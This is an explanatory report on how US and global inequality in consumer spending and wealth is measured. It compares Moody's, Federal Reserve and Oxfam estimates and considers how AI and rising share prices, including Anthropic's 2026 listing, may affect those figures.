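This claim comes from Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Analytics. In early 2025, Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending* reported his estimate that the top 10 percent of earners, those making about $250,000 or more, accounted for 49.7 percent of consumer spending, up from about 36 percent three decades earlier. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) put the share at 49.2 percent for the second quarter. Both articles called their figure a record, so Moody's must have revised its earlier estimate down before the second article appeared.

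The latest figure, from a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2026), is lower at 45.8 percent for 2025, after Moody's changed its method to account for taxes.

Moody's doesn't observe what anyone buys. As Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains, it works backward from data on wealth.

1. It combines the Federal Reserve's figures for the flow of money into financial assets with survey data on which income groups hold those assets. This gives an estimate of each group's saving.
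2. It subtracts that saving from the group's disposable income.
3. It counts whatever is left as spending.

Any error in a group's estimated income or saving carries over into its estimated spending. Antoine Levy, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that most estimates give the top tenth 30 to 37 percent of disposable income. Since people with high incomes usually save a larger share of them, the top tenth's share of spending should be lower than its share of income.

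Suppose US households together have $100 of disposable income, spend $95 and save $5. If the top tenth receives $37 but does 45.8 percent of the spending, it spends $43.50, or $6.50 more than its income. Everyone else then spends $51.50 out of $63 and saves 18 percent. Rich households could spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, because capital gains aren't part of disposable income. It is much harder to believe that the other 90 percent save almost a fifth of what they receive.

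The official survey has the opposite problem. It puts the top tenth's share of spending at 22.9 percent in 2024, slightly less than the 23.5 percent of 2014. But the survey now captures less than 60 percent of the spending in the national accounts, and people with very high incomes are the most reluctant to answer it. Hoham and Yang found in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* that the top fifth has about 47 percent of income in this survey and 60 percent in the SCF, which covers the rich better.

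Horwich also describes a prototype government series that scales the survey up to match the national accounts. In that series, the top tenth's share was 26.3 percent in 2000 and 25.7 percent in 2023. Scaling corrects the total for each type of spending, but the split between rich and poor still comes from the survey.

| Estimate | Top 10 percent's share | Top 20 percent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, before the tax change | 49.2% (second quarter of 2025) | – |
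| Moody's, after the tax change | 45.8% (2025) | 57.2% (2020s average) |
| Hoham and Yang | – | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) |
| Consumer Expenditure Survey | 22.9% (2024) | 38.3% (2020s average) |
| Survey scaled to national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | – |

The top tenth's true share of spending is probably between 26 percent and Levy's ceiling of 37 percent, though the ceiling depends on disputed estimates of top incomes. Zandi is less confident in the level than in the share's steady rise over 30 to 35 years. The size of that rise is also uncertain. Hoham and Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used Zandi's approach with an adjustment for taxes and found that the top fifth's share of spending rose by only 4 points between the 1990s and the 2020s, from 53 to 57 percent, while its share of wealth rose by 10 points.

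Other sources show a modest recent gap. Horwich reports that in a New York Fed panel of 200,000 households, retail spending since 2020 has grown by 36 percent among the top third of earners and 29 percent among the bottom third, not adjusted for inflation. Moody's puts spending growth at 62 percent for the top tenth over roughly the same period, and its narrower income group probably doesn't explain all of the difference. *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (Axios, 2026) reports that most of the gap in the New York Fed data opened in 2023, when pandemic relief ran out. New York Fed researchers think wealth gains and inflation explain the gap better than wages do.

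In June 2026, Zandi still saw no sign of the divide closing (Fortune, 2026). By August, *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) had reported newer data suggesting that it was, along with economists' warning that credit may be hiding the real picture.

Hoham and Yang also tested whether an economy so dependent on rich shoppers is fragile. They simulated mild recessions using the wealth and income patterns of 1998 and of 2022. With the more concentrated pattern of 2022, a fall in asset returns reduces total consumption slightly more, and a rise in unemployment reduces it slightly less.

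### When the same people are at the top of every ranking

All these spending estimates rank households by income, which can place a retired couple with a large portfolio and a small pension too low. The Federal Reserve's report on the 2025 SCF also examines family spending by wealth. Ranking the same households by income, consumption and wealth together is more thorough.

Suppose three households have incomes of $50,000, $50,000 and $100,000. One has $800,000 of wealth and the other two have $100,000 each. The separate Gini coefficients for income and wealth are the same whichever household has the $800,000, so they don't show whether the top earner has 80 percent of the wealth or 10 percent.

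*Inequality in 3‐D* (Fisher, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to income, consumption and wealth in the SCF from 1989 to 2016 and found that inequality in the combined distributions rose. *Inequality and mobility over the past half century* (Johnson and Fisher, 2018) reports that, in an earlier version of the work, it rose faster than inequality in any single measure. According to Equitable Growth's *Inequality of income, wealth, or consumption?*, people with high incomes had become more likely to have high consumption and wealth too, and people with low incomes more likely to have little of either. The SCF records only part of what families spend, so its consumption figures are less reliable than its income and wealth figures.

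If low income and low wealth increasingly go together, people who lose their jobs are less likely to have savings to live on. Consumption inequality may then follow income inequality more closely than it did in Krueger and Perri's data.

### What AI could do to these figures

Consumption data could be slow to show that AI is displacing workers. Suppose the worker in the first example permanently loses half her income but expects to find an equivalent job within a year. She borrows $29,000 and spends $59,000 in year 1. In year 2 she realizes her old pay isn't coming back. She has 29 years left, an income of $30,000 a year and a debt to repay, so she cuts her spending to $29,000. The consumption Gini is almost zero in year 1 and 0.17 in year 2, even though her income fell only in year 1. Unemployment benefits would delay the drop in spending further.

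How much consumption inequality rises may depend on how AI affects pay. If AI makes individual careers less predictable but doesn't change each group's average pay, people could use savings and credit to offset much of the effect on their consumption. If it permanently lowers a whole occupation's pay relative to others, Krueger and Perri's results for differences between groups suggest that the occupation's relative consumption would also fall.

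Surveys record spending rather than the value of what people receive, so they can misstate how cheap or free AI services affect consumption inequality. Suppose a rich family replaces a $6,000-a-year tutor with an AI tutor that costs $240 a year. Its recorded spending falls by $5,760, which narrows the measured gap between rich and poor even if the child learns just as much. If a poor family that could never afford a tutor starts using a free AI tutor, the gap in what the two families consume narrows, but the recorded figures don't change. Small payments may also go unrecorded. Respondents to the Consumer Expenditure Survey already have particular trouble remembering media subscriptions, and AI subscriptions seem just as easy to forget.

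AI could also distort the correction that Aguiar and Bils use. If rich families replace tutors, travel agents and other expensive services with AI that does the work cheaply, their spending shifts away from luxuries, which the method would count as a fall in their total spending. The method can correct for changes that affect rich and poor households in the same proportion, but not for changes that mostly affect the rich.

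## Why do estimates of wealth inequality differ, and what do rising share prices do to them?

If income and consumption statistics miss the first large gains from AI, those gains should show up mainly in wealth statistics. But researchers have to estimate US household wealth from interviews, tax returns and company filings, and their results differ most for the richest households.

### Four ways to estimate wealth

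The SCF asks families what they own and owe, and relies on their own estimates of what their home or business would sell for. Because a random sample of a few thousand families would include hardly any very rich ones, the Federal Reserve draws one sample from addresses across the country and a second from tax-based records to find families likely to be wealthy. Staff completed 4,367 interviews for the 2025 survey, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), a blog post on the survey's tables. The survey deliberately excludes people on the *Forbes* 400 list.

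Federal Reserve staff build the Distributional Financial Accounts (DFA) from this survey and the national totals in three steps.

1. They adjust the survey's categories of assets and debts to match those in the national accounts.
2. They estimate what each group owned in the quarters between surveys, and project its holdings forward from the latest survey.
3. They turn these estimates into percentages and apply them to the national totals.

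If the second step assigns half of all shares to the top 1 percent, and the total in the national accounts is $50 trillion, the group's shares are worth $25 trillion in the DFA. The total is fairly reliable and up to date, but the split depends on a survey that may be several years old.

Capitalization starts from tax returns, which record the income from an asset but not its value. Researchers divide that income by an assumed rate of return to estimate what the asset is worth.

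Publishers of rich lists, such as *Forbes* and Bloomberg, estimate each person's wealth individually. Reporters look up a billionaire's shareholdings in company filings, multiply them by the share price, estimate the value of private companies and subtract any debts they know of. This works well for a founder whose fortune is mostly shares in one listed company, but less well for someone with many private investments and undisclosed loans.

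### Dividing income by a rate of return

The calculation behind capitalization is simple:

wealth = income from an asset / rate of return on the asset

A tax return shows the interest a person earned but not the rate, so a woman who reports $1 million of interest could own $20 million of bonds and deposits that pay 5 percent or $50 million that pay 2 percent.

The simplest assumption is that everyone earns the same return on the same type of asset, so each person's share of the national total for that asset matches their share of the reported income from it. Saez and Zucman relied mostly on this assumption in their first capitalization estimates, published in 2016. The assumption overstates top wealth if the rich earn higher returns. *Top Wealth in America*, by Smith, Zidar and Zwick, found that they do, using tax records that link people to the sources of their capital income. Rich people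 received more of their interest from assets with high yields and more risk of default, such as corporate loans, and in recent years their return on interest-bearing assets was about 3.5 times the average.

Suppose Americans own $1,000 billion of bonds and deposits, which pay $20 billion of interest a year, and the richest 0.1 percent receive $8 billion of it.

1. The average return is 2 percent. If everyone earns it, the richest 0.1 percent own 8/0.02 = $400 billion, or 40 percent of the total.
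2. If they earn 3.5 times the average, or 7 percent, they own 8/0.07 = $114 billion, or 11 percent.
3. Everyone else then owns the other $886 billion and earns about 1.4 percent on it.

Falling interest rates can enlarge the error that comes from assuming everyone earns the same return. If most people earn 8 percent and the rich earn 10 percent, assuming equal returns overstates the rich group's holdings by about a quarter. If most people earn 1 percent and the rich earn 5 percent, it can make those holdings look several times larger than they are. Part of the estimated increase in top wealth under the equal-returns method may therefore come from the long decline in interest rates.

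*Top Wealth in the United States*, an early version of the work, estimated that the richest 0.1 percent held more than 20 percent of US wealth if returns were assumed to be equal, but about 15 percent if they were allowed to vary. The table shows the later estimates. The 1989 figures come from subtracting the reported increases from the 2016 shares.

| Share of US wealth | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% |
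|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2021), for 1989 | 23.9% | 9.9% | 4.0% |
| The same version, for 2016 | 31.5% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2023), the published version, for 2016 | – | 15.7% | 7.1% |

Even the lower estimates show a large increase in concentration. The richest 1 percent's share of wealth rose 7.6 percentage points in 27 years, and the richest 0.1 percent accounted for 5.1 of those points.

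Saez and Zucman later revised their method to allow for higher returns at the top and more wealth in private businesses. In their 2022 reply, *Top Wealth in America*, which has the same main title as the paper it criticizes, they wrote that the two sets of estimates had become close in level and trend, except for the richest 0.01 percent. They argued that Smith and his co-authors had underestimated billionaires' holdings of company shares by a factor of 2.1, based on filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. They also put interest-bearing assets at the top 1.6 times higher, because the 3.5 figure relied partly on a small and unrepresentative sample of investment funds.

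In the example above, multiplying $114 billion by 1.6 gives $183 billion, or 18 percent of all bonds and deposits. That is well below the 40 percent implied by assuming equal returns, so much of the original correction remains even if the objection is right.

Saez and Zucman have the stronger evidence on billionaires' stock, because large shareholders have to disclose their holdings, whereas stock that pays no dividend produces no income to capitalize. The 2023 version estimates that the richest 0.001 percent hold 3.2 percent of all wealth. If half of that were listed stock, and the stock's true value were 2.1 times the estimate, the group would hold about 5 percent. The dispute over interest is harder to settle because it depends on which investment funds best represent those the rich use.

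### A record share in one source, little change in another

The DFA figures have mostly risen since early 2025. The table combines FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* and *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (all 2026). The latest wealth share comes from Beren.

| Quarter | Top 1 percent's share of all wealth | Its share of financial assets | Its wealth, trillions of dollars |
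|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | 30.8% | – | 49.8 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 31.1% | 35.1% | 52.1 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 31.7% | 35.5% | 54.5 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | – | 35.7% | 55.4 |
| First quarter 2026 | – | 35.7% | 55.0 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 32.5% | 36.5% | – |

The record share has risen from 31.7 percent to 32.5 percent, but the series doesn't go back far enough to include earlier peaks. Piketty estimated that the top 1 percent held nearly half of all wealth in 1928 and 1929, just before the Great Depression, according to CT Mirror (2026).

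The 2025 SCF seems to show a different trend from the DFA. The Federal Reserve's summary of the survey describes wealth inequality as little changed since 2022. The top 1 percent held about 35 percent of wealth in the 2022 survey, so its share is presumably still around a third. Over roughly the same period, the DFA share rose 2 points, from 29.7 percent at the end of 2022, according to FRED's *Share of Total Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2024), to 31.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

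The record is partly a projection. According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* page, staff use statistical models to extrapolate every quarter after the third quarter of 2022 until they can add a newer survey. They published the figures for the second quarter of 2026 on September 18, three weeks before the 2025 survey came out. In 2023, they added the new survey about two months after publishing it. If they do the same this time, the next release would replace three years of projections, and the record could move up or down.

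The SCF could also be missing part of the increase because it leaves out the 400 richest people. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports from Federal Reserve data that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew 68 percent. Elon Musk, one of the people left out of the SCF, has $668 billion, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited by CBS News. That is almost 0.4 percent of total household wealth, which was about $172 trillion in late 2025 (the top 1 percent's $54.5 trillion divided by its 31.7 percent share).

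Revisions are another reason not to read much into small changes. In March 2024, the Federal Reserve corrected an error in how it distributed several assets from the 2022 survey, which changed its estimates of net worth modestly. A change to its models in 2023 lowered its estimates of poorer groups' recent wealth.

"Little changed" also leaves out much of what the survey found. Bureaucracy Times lists the largest changes in median net worth after inflation.

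| Group | Median net worth, 2025 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All families | $215,900 | +2% |
| Least wealthy quarter | $1,700 | −56% |
| Families under 35 | $33,000 | −23% |
| Black non-Hispanic families | $36,800 | −25% |
| Tenth with the highest usual income | $3,669,900 | +31% |

The 2 percent increase for all families amounts to $4,800, well within the margin of error. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it could vary by chance, is about $10,400 if the two surveys are independent. The increase for the top tenth is much larger. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) calls this group the richest tenth, but the survey's table ranks families by usual income, not wealth. A high-income group can therefore become much wealthier without a similar rise in the share of wealth held by the wealthiest families.

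Losses at the bottom barely change wealth shares. The median family in the least wealthy quarter had $3,800 in 2022 and $1,700 in 2025. If all of the roughly 33 million families in that quarter lost $2,100, the total would be about $70 billion, or 0.04 percent of household wealth. That is too small to notice in a top share or a Gini coefficient, but losing $2,100 could leave one of these families unable to repair a car. The proportion of families who fell behind on loan payments rose from 12.2 to 19.6 percent between the 2022 and 2025 surveys.

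### Pensions and Social Security

The DFA and the SCF also show different levels of wealth inequality because they count different assets. Both include retirement accounts that belong to the saver, but only the DFA include rights to traditional pensions, which pay a set amount for life. The Federal Reserve values these rights at the present value of the benefits people have earned, which is the sum that would pay for them if invested today.

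Traditional pensions are spread much more evenly than shares. In early 2026, the top 0.1 percent held 1.6 percent of pension rights (FRED, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026), and the rest of the top 1 percent held 5.0 percent (FRED, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th*, 2026). If these rights make up a tenth of household wealth, removing them would raise the top 1 percent's share from 32.5 to about 35.4 percent, since (32.5 − 0.1 × 6.6)/0.9 = 35.4. The choice of whether to count these pensions could alone explain most of the gap between the two sources.

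Pensions can affect the trend too. The FRED Blog cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that larger pension entitlements and a stock market rebound raised the assets of households between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The gap between these households' share of wealth and the share held by households between the 90th and 99th percentiles narrowed sharply between 2019 and 2022, then widened again.

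Neither source counts Social Security, the public pension system, although for many Americans its benefits are worth more than anything they own. Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin have argued that once Social Security is included, top wealth shares have changed little over about three decades. A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose the top 1 percent's share of ordinary wealth rises from 24 to 32 percent, while Social Security grows from 10 to 25 percent of the value of ordinary wealth. If the top 1 percent holds 1 percent of Social Security both times, its share of the combined total rises only from about 22 to 26 percent.

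| | Start | End | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary wealth | 24.0% | 32.0% | 8.0 points |
| Share with Social Security included | 21.9% | 25.8% | 3.9 points |

The added amount can grow because people live longer, because more of them are near retirement, or because interest rates fall. A benefit of $20,000 a year for 20 years has a present value of about $249,000 at an interest rate of 5 percent and $327,000 at 2 percent. A fall in the rate from 5 to 2 percent therefore raises a retiree's measured wealth by about $78,000 without changing her monthly check.

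Researchers also have to decide whether to subtract workers' future payroll taxes from their Social Security wealth. John Sabelhaus and Alice Henriques Volz do, which leaves young workers with much less of this wealth than people near retirement.

The case for counting Social Security as wealth is that people save less because they expect to receive it, so ignoring it makes them look poorer than they are. But nobody can sell it, borrow against it or leave it to their children, and Congress can change it. Including it makes sense for measuring how well people can live in retirement, but much less sense for measuring who can fund a company or a political campaign.

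### How much share prices move the top share

A record 33 percent of household wealth was in stocks at the end of 2025, compared with about 30 percent in 2021 and 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), which links the latest rise to the AI rally. Beren reports that the top 1 percent own about 51 percent of stocks and mutual funds. These figures are enough for a rough estimate of what a change in share prices does to the top share:

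new top share = (s + g·e·q) / (1 + g·e)

Here s is the top group's share of all wealth, e the fraction of all wealth in stocks, q the group's share of those stocks, and g the change in share prices. If prices rise by 10 percent, g·e is 0.033, and the top 1 percent's share goes from 32.5 to 33.1 percent. If prices fall by 30 percent, the share drops to 30.5 percent. These estimates are approximate because the figures for e (33 percent) and q (51 percent) may define stocks differently, for example in how they treat retirement accounts.

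On this formula, prices would have to rise about 23 percent, with nothing else changing, to increase the top share by as much as it rose in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The quarterly figures fit the idea that stocks drive much of the movement. Between the first and fourth quarters of 2025, the value of stocks held by the top 0.1 percent rose from $11.3 trillion to $13.7 trillion, according to FRED's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). This increase equals more than 40 percent of the rise in the top 1 percent's wealth over those quarters. In the first quarter of 2026, the value of the same group's stocks fell by about $350 billion, and the top 1 percent's total wealth fell by about $320 billion.

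A stock market crash would reduce measured wealth inequality without making any poor household better off. The bottom half's share of wealth can also fall for reasons that have little to do with stocks. Beren notes that this share, now 2.3 percent, dropped below 1 percent after the housing crash because the group's wealth was mostly in mortgaged homes.

### Who gains when share prices rise?

Prices can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they accept a lower return. For a share that pays the same dividend forever,

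price = yearly dividend / required return

A share that pays $5 a year is worth $100 if investors require a 5 percent return. Its value doubles to $200 if the dividend rises to $10, or if the dividend stays at $5 and investors require only 2.5 percent. Wealth statistics show the same gain in both cases, but an owner who keeps her shares receives more income only in the first.

Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues, in *Asset-Price Redistribution*, developed a measure of who benefits from changes in valuation that do not come from changes in dividends. They found that the benefit depends on how much a person sells over time, minus how much she buys, rather than on how much she owns. In simplified form,

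gain = sum over years of (shares sold − shares bought) × rise in price / (1 + r)^t

where t is the number of years from now and r is the interest rate. Suppose the price has just doubled from $100 to $200 because the required return fell.

| Person | Shares owned | Trade this year | Rise in measured wealth | Gain from the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retiree | 100 | Sells 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
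| Founder | 10,000 | None, now or later | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| Young worker | 0 | Buys 100 | 0 | −$10,000 |

The founder's measured wealth rises by far the most, but her shares will pay her the same dividends as before. The worker's measured wealth is unchanged, but she has lost $10,000 because she pays twice as much for the same dividends.

Using Norwegian household data, Moll, Fagereng and colleagues reported in the 2025 published version of their paper that rising valuations redistributed large amounts from the young to the old and from the poor to the wealthy. How much each person gained depended on what they bought and sold, not on how much their recorded wealth rose. *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality*, by Greenwald, Leombroni and colleagues, similarly concluded that young people with little wealth lose the most and wealthy older people gain. A 25-year-old still has decades of saving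 ahead and has to do it at lower returns.

Unsold wealth also matters because it provides security. Someone who can sell shares in an emergency is safer than someone who can't, even if the emergency never comes. Unsold wealth can also serve as collateral, so a founder can borrow against her shares and spend the money without selling any.

The most important objection is about power. A higher share price doesn't give the founder more votes, but it lets her raise money while giving up less of the company. To raise $10 billion, her company has to give new investors 9.1 percent of its shares if it is worth $100 billion beforehand, but 4.8 percent if it is worth $200 billion. She can also use shares to buy other companies, or donate them to causes and campaigns. In an email quoted by CT Mirror, Piketty raised the possibility that the super-rich could capture the state. Fagereng and colleagues'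 formula is designed to measure what people can afford to consume, not their power.

Both views can be right about the same founder, because one concerns her living standard and the other her influence. If share prices double because investors accept lower returns, her living standard may rise little but her influence may rise a lot. If prices double because expected profits rise, and those profits arrive, she gains on both counts.

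### Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the price rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week, the shares had fallen below $83, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune. By December 4, they were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune.

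Based on the first-day figures, the company had about 18 billion shares, making it worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $2.2 trillion on December 4. The offering covered about 5 percent of the shares, so most of the roughly $700 billion increase belongs to people and institutions that kept the shares they held before the listing.

An early employee with 100,000 shares would have held stock worth $8.3 million at the offer price, $9.7 million at the end of the first day and about $12 million on December 4. If she sold none, she would have had no income from these changes. Insiders usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, so the price on the first day she is allowed to sell may matter more to her. Someone who bought at the first day's closing price of about $97 and sold a week later for less than $83 lost at least $14 a share, a loss that the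 investor who sold to him avoided.

The price alone can't show whether investors expect more profit or accept a lower return. If payouts to shareholders grow steadily, a company's value is roughly next year's payout divided by the required return minus the growth rate. Suppose investors require an 8 percent return and expect payouts to grow by 3 percent a year. A value of $1.5 trillion then implies a payout of about $75 billion next year, and $2.2 trillion implies about $110 billion. But a $75 billion payout would also justify a value of $2.2 trillion if investors required a return of only about 6.4 percent. A young company is likely to pay out little at first and much more later, so its value depends heavily on the distant future, and small changes in expected payouts or the required return can move its price a lot.

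When an AI company's share price rises, higher expected profits are the more natural explanation, since a fall in required returns should raise the price of many other shares too. If those profits never arrive, the employee who sold early keeps her gain at the expense of whoever bought her shares. Some of the profits may also be taken from competitors. Their share prices should then fall, and total wealth rises by less than Anthropic's value does.

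The DFA value assets at the end of each quarter, so the fourth-quarter figure will depend on the share price at the end of December and won't reflect earlier swings. The $700 billion difference is about 0.4 percent of US household wealth. If the top 1 percent owned all of it, their share would rise by almost 0.3 percentage points, about a fifth of its total increase in the year to mid-2026. The actual effect should be smaller, because foreigners and less wealthy households also own part of the company, directly or through funds and other companies.

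Listing an AI company on the stock market could also change measured wealth without making anyone richer. The national totals behind the DFA include shares in private corporations, whose value statisticians have to estimate because the shares have no market price. If their estimate for an AI company is too low, measured household wealth will jump when the company goes public. The SCF instead asks owners what their private companies are worth.

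Rising share prices would cause the most error in capitalization, which estimates wealth from income. An employee whose shares pay no dividends appears to own nothing, however high the price goes. If she sells shares for a gain of $10 million and researchers treat that gain as a year's income from assets earning 5 percent, they will estimate her wealth at $200 million, most of which doesn't exist. Researchers therefore have to decide how much weight to give realized gains, and that decision could matter more as AI companies go public.

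## What can rankings by net wealth tell us, and where do they mislead?

In January 2026, the charity Oxfam reported that the world's 12 richest people owned more than the poorest half of humanity, over four billion people. Rankings like this show how much a few people own, but they are a much less reliable guide to who is poor, and rankings of countries by wealth inequality can put Sweden next to South Africa.

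Oxfam builds its comparison in three steps, which it set out in Oxfam's *Resisting the Rule of the Super-Rich Methodology note* (2026).

1. It estimates what the poorest half owns. Total personal wealth was $479.7 trillion in 2024, or $493.7 trillion in November 2025 prices, according to the World Inequality Database, which Piketty and other economists run. The poorest half's share was 0.52 percent, or $2.567 trillion.
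2. It ranks billionaires by their net wealth on the *Forbes* list.
3. It adds up their fortunes from the top until the sum passes the total from step 1. On November 30, 2025, that took 12 people, who had $2.635 trillion.

### From 85 people to 12

Oxfam first made this comparison in January 2014 (Oxfam 2017). The bank Credit Suisse had estimated that the poorest half owned 0.7 percent of the world's wealth, or $1.7 trillion. The 85 richest people on the *Forbes* list together owned more. Credit Suisse counted only adults, so Oxfam assumed that children were spread evenly across the distribution and shared their parents' wealth.

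The number then fell to 80 and then 62, according to the Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester, and to 8 in January 2017. Oxfam later recalculated most of these figures with newer data. The table combines Oxfam's first and revised counts, including the 2010 figure that Fortune (2016) reported.

| Year of the data | Billionaires needed, as first published | After revision |
|---|---|---|
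| 2010 | 388 | 211 |
| 2013 | 85 | 83 |
| 2014 | 80 | 62 |
| 2015 | 62 | 9, then 55 |
| 2016 | 8 | 61 |
| 2017 | 42 | – |

In 2017, new data from India and China cut the estimated wealth of the poorest half of the world's population to $409 billion. The same data would have lowered the previous year's count of the richest people who together owned as much as that half from 62 to 9, according to Oxfam's press release *Pre-Davos report shows gap between richest and poor is greater than feared*. A year later, further data on China, India and Russia raised the 2016 estimate to $1,581 billion and the count for that year from 8 to 61, according to Oxfam's *Reward Work, Not Wealth Methodology note* (2018).

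The headline number therefore fell from 62 people to 8 in one year, while the revised data show a slight rise, from 55 to 61. Oxfam warned readers not to compare counts from different reports, but publishing a new number every January encourages that comparison.

In 2024, Oxfam led instead with the five richest men, whose fortunes had more than doubled since 2020 while almost five billion people lost wealth (Oxfam's *Inequality Inc. Methodology note* (2024)). None of the 19 statistics in Oxfam's *Takers not makers Methodology Note* (2025) compared billionaires' wealth with that of the poorest half, and the press reported that the richest 1 percent owned 45 percent of global wealth (DW's *Billionaires growing richer faster than ever, says Oxfam* (2025)). The early counts used Credit Suisse data and *Forbes*'s annual list, while the 2026 count of 12 uses the World Inequality Database and *Forbes*'s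 real-time list.

### Debts

Net wealth subtracts debts, so a new American lawyer who owes $150,000 ranks below a subsistence farmer with a hut and two goats. Mark Littlewood of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, made this objection in City AM's *Economists slam Oxfam report on billionaires vs the world's poorest people* (2017).

Oxfam replied that such people are too few to matter. North Americans made up only 1 percent of the poorest half, while 70 percent of that half lived in low-income countries. Anthony Shorrocks, the lead author of the Credit Suisse estimates, calculated that 108.6 million of the 2.4 billion adults in the poorest half, or fewer than 5 percent, had negative wealth, according to the World Economic Forum's *How should we measure global wealth?* (2016). Nor can all debtors in rich countries expect high incomes. Credit Suisse found that the people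 with the least wealth were disproportionately young, single or poorly educated, and some borrow to get by.

Oxfam is right about the number of people, but the debts are large. In the data behind the count of eight, the poorest tenth had net debts of $1.1 trillion, of which Europeans and North Americans owed almost $1 trillion. The other four tenths in the poorest half owned $1.5 trillion, so the debts canceled most of that wealth in the total for the poorest half.

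Oxfam's figures for 2017 allow a recalculation with the debt set to zero.

1. The five poorest tenths had −0.43, 0.05, 0.13, 0.28 and 0.50 percent of the world's wealth, which adds up to 0.53 percent.
2. World wealth was $280.3 trillion, so the poorest half had $1,486 billion. The 42 richest people had $1,498 billion.
3. Replacing −0.43 with zero raises the poorest half's share to 0.96 percent, or $2,691 billion. Matching that takes 128 people.

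This removes the debt of the poorest tenth as a group, not of each person in it. Some people in that tenth had positive wealth, up to $89 each. Counting them would add at most $44.5 billion (500 million adults times $89), which the wealth of a few more billionaires would cover.

Changing the treatment of debt therefore triples the count for 2017. For 2016, it raised the count from 8 to 56 on the original data and from 61 to 181 on the revised data. The change barely affects the richest 1 percent's share of the world's wealth, which goes from 50.1 to 49.9 percent. Oxfam responds that 128 people owning as much as 3.7 billion people is still extreme, and this is correct. But a number that can triple with one reasonable change of method shouldn't be quoted as if it were precise.

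### A child with one dollar

Adding up negative wealth also produces absurd results. A column in City AM pointed out that the most indebted person in the world is richer than the next two billion people, because their combined wealth is even further below zero. In the 2017 data, the poorest three tenths of adults, about 1.5 billion people, had −0.25 percent of world wealth, or about −$700 billion, so a child with one dollar and no debts had more wealth than all of them combined.

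The financial journalist Felix Salmon concluded that people should stop adding up the wealth of the poor. According to a defender of Oxfam in Common Dreams (2015), Oxfam replied by leaving out the poorest tenth. The next four tenths had about as much wealth as the 147 richest billionaires.

This answers the objection, because no large debts are left to cancel other people's savings. The second and third tenths in the 2017 data had about $500 billion, far more than the child's dollar. Although 147 is less memorable than 85, it would have been a better headline figure from the start.

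### Exchange rates

Oxfam converts all wealth into dollars at market exchange rates. In 2017, it defended this by arguing that currency swings can't explain lasting inequality. The dollar had fallen and risen a lot since 2000, yet the poorest half never had more than 1.5 percent of the world's wealth.

This corrects for changes in exchange rates but not for their level. Local goods cost less in poor countries, so market rates understate what people there can buy with their wealth. Suppose a dollar trades for 20 units of a country's currency, but 10 units buy there what a dollar buys in the United States. A farmer's plot worth 20,000 units is then worth $1,000 at the market rate and $2,000 in purchasing power.

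Oxfam acknowledged in 2018 that wealth can also be compared by purchasing power, but it kept market exchange rates because rich people's assets trade internationally. Market rates are useful for judging who could buy a company or a football club, but less suited to judging whether a family in rural India could replace its roof.

The choice may explain a large gap between two 2026 estimates of global wealth from the same group of economists.

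| Estimate | Poorest half's share | Richest 1 percent's share |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse for 2017, used by Oxfam | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| World Inequality Database for 2023, used by Oxfam | 0.52% | 43.8% |
| World Inequality Report 2026 | 2% | 37% |

The last row comes from *Global Economic Inequality*, the opening chapter of the World Inequality Lab's World Inequality Report 2026. The poorest half of adults own about €6,500 each, according to Bloomberg Government's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). The chapter's averages imply total world wealth of about €740 trillion, far more than Oxfam's $480 trillion. Converting at purchasing power would increase both the total and the poorest half's share, so it probably explains much of the gap.

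If the poorest half had 2 percent of Oxfam's total, they would own $9.9 trillion. That is more than half of the $18.3 trillion that all 3,129 billionaires had in November 2025, so matching it would probably take the several hundred richest people instead of the richest 12. The World Inequality Lab compares the poorest half with larger groups. The richest 5,600 adults have 3 percent of the world's wealth, more than the poorest half, and the richest 56,000 have three times as much as the poorest half.

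### Pensions and future earnings

None of these estimates count public pensions or future earnings as wealth. Suppose the new lawyer can expect to earn $30,000 a year more for 40 years because of her degree. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the extra pay is worth about $515,000 today, more than three times her debt. Few people would call her poorer than the farmer, who has no such prospect.

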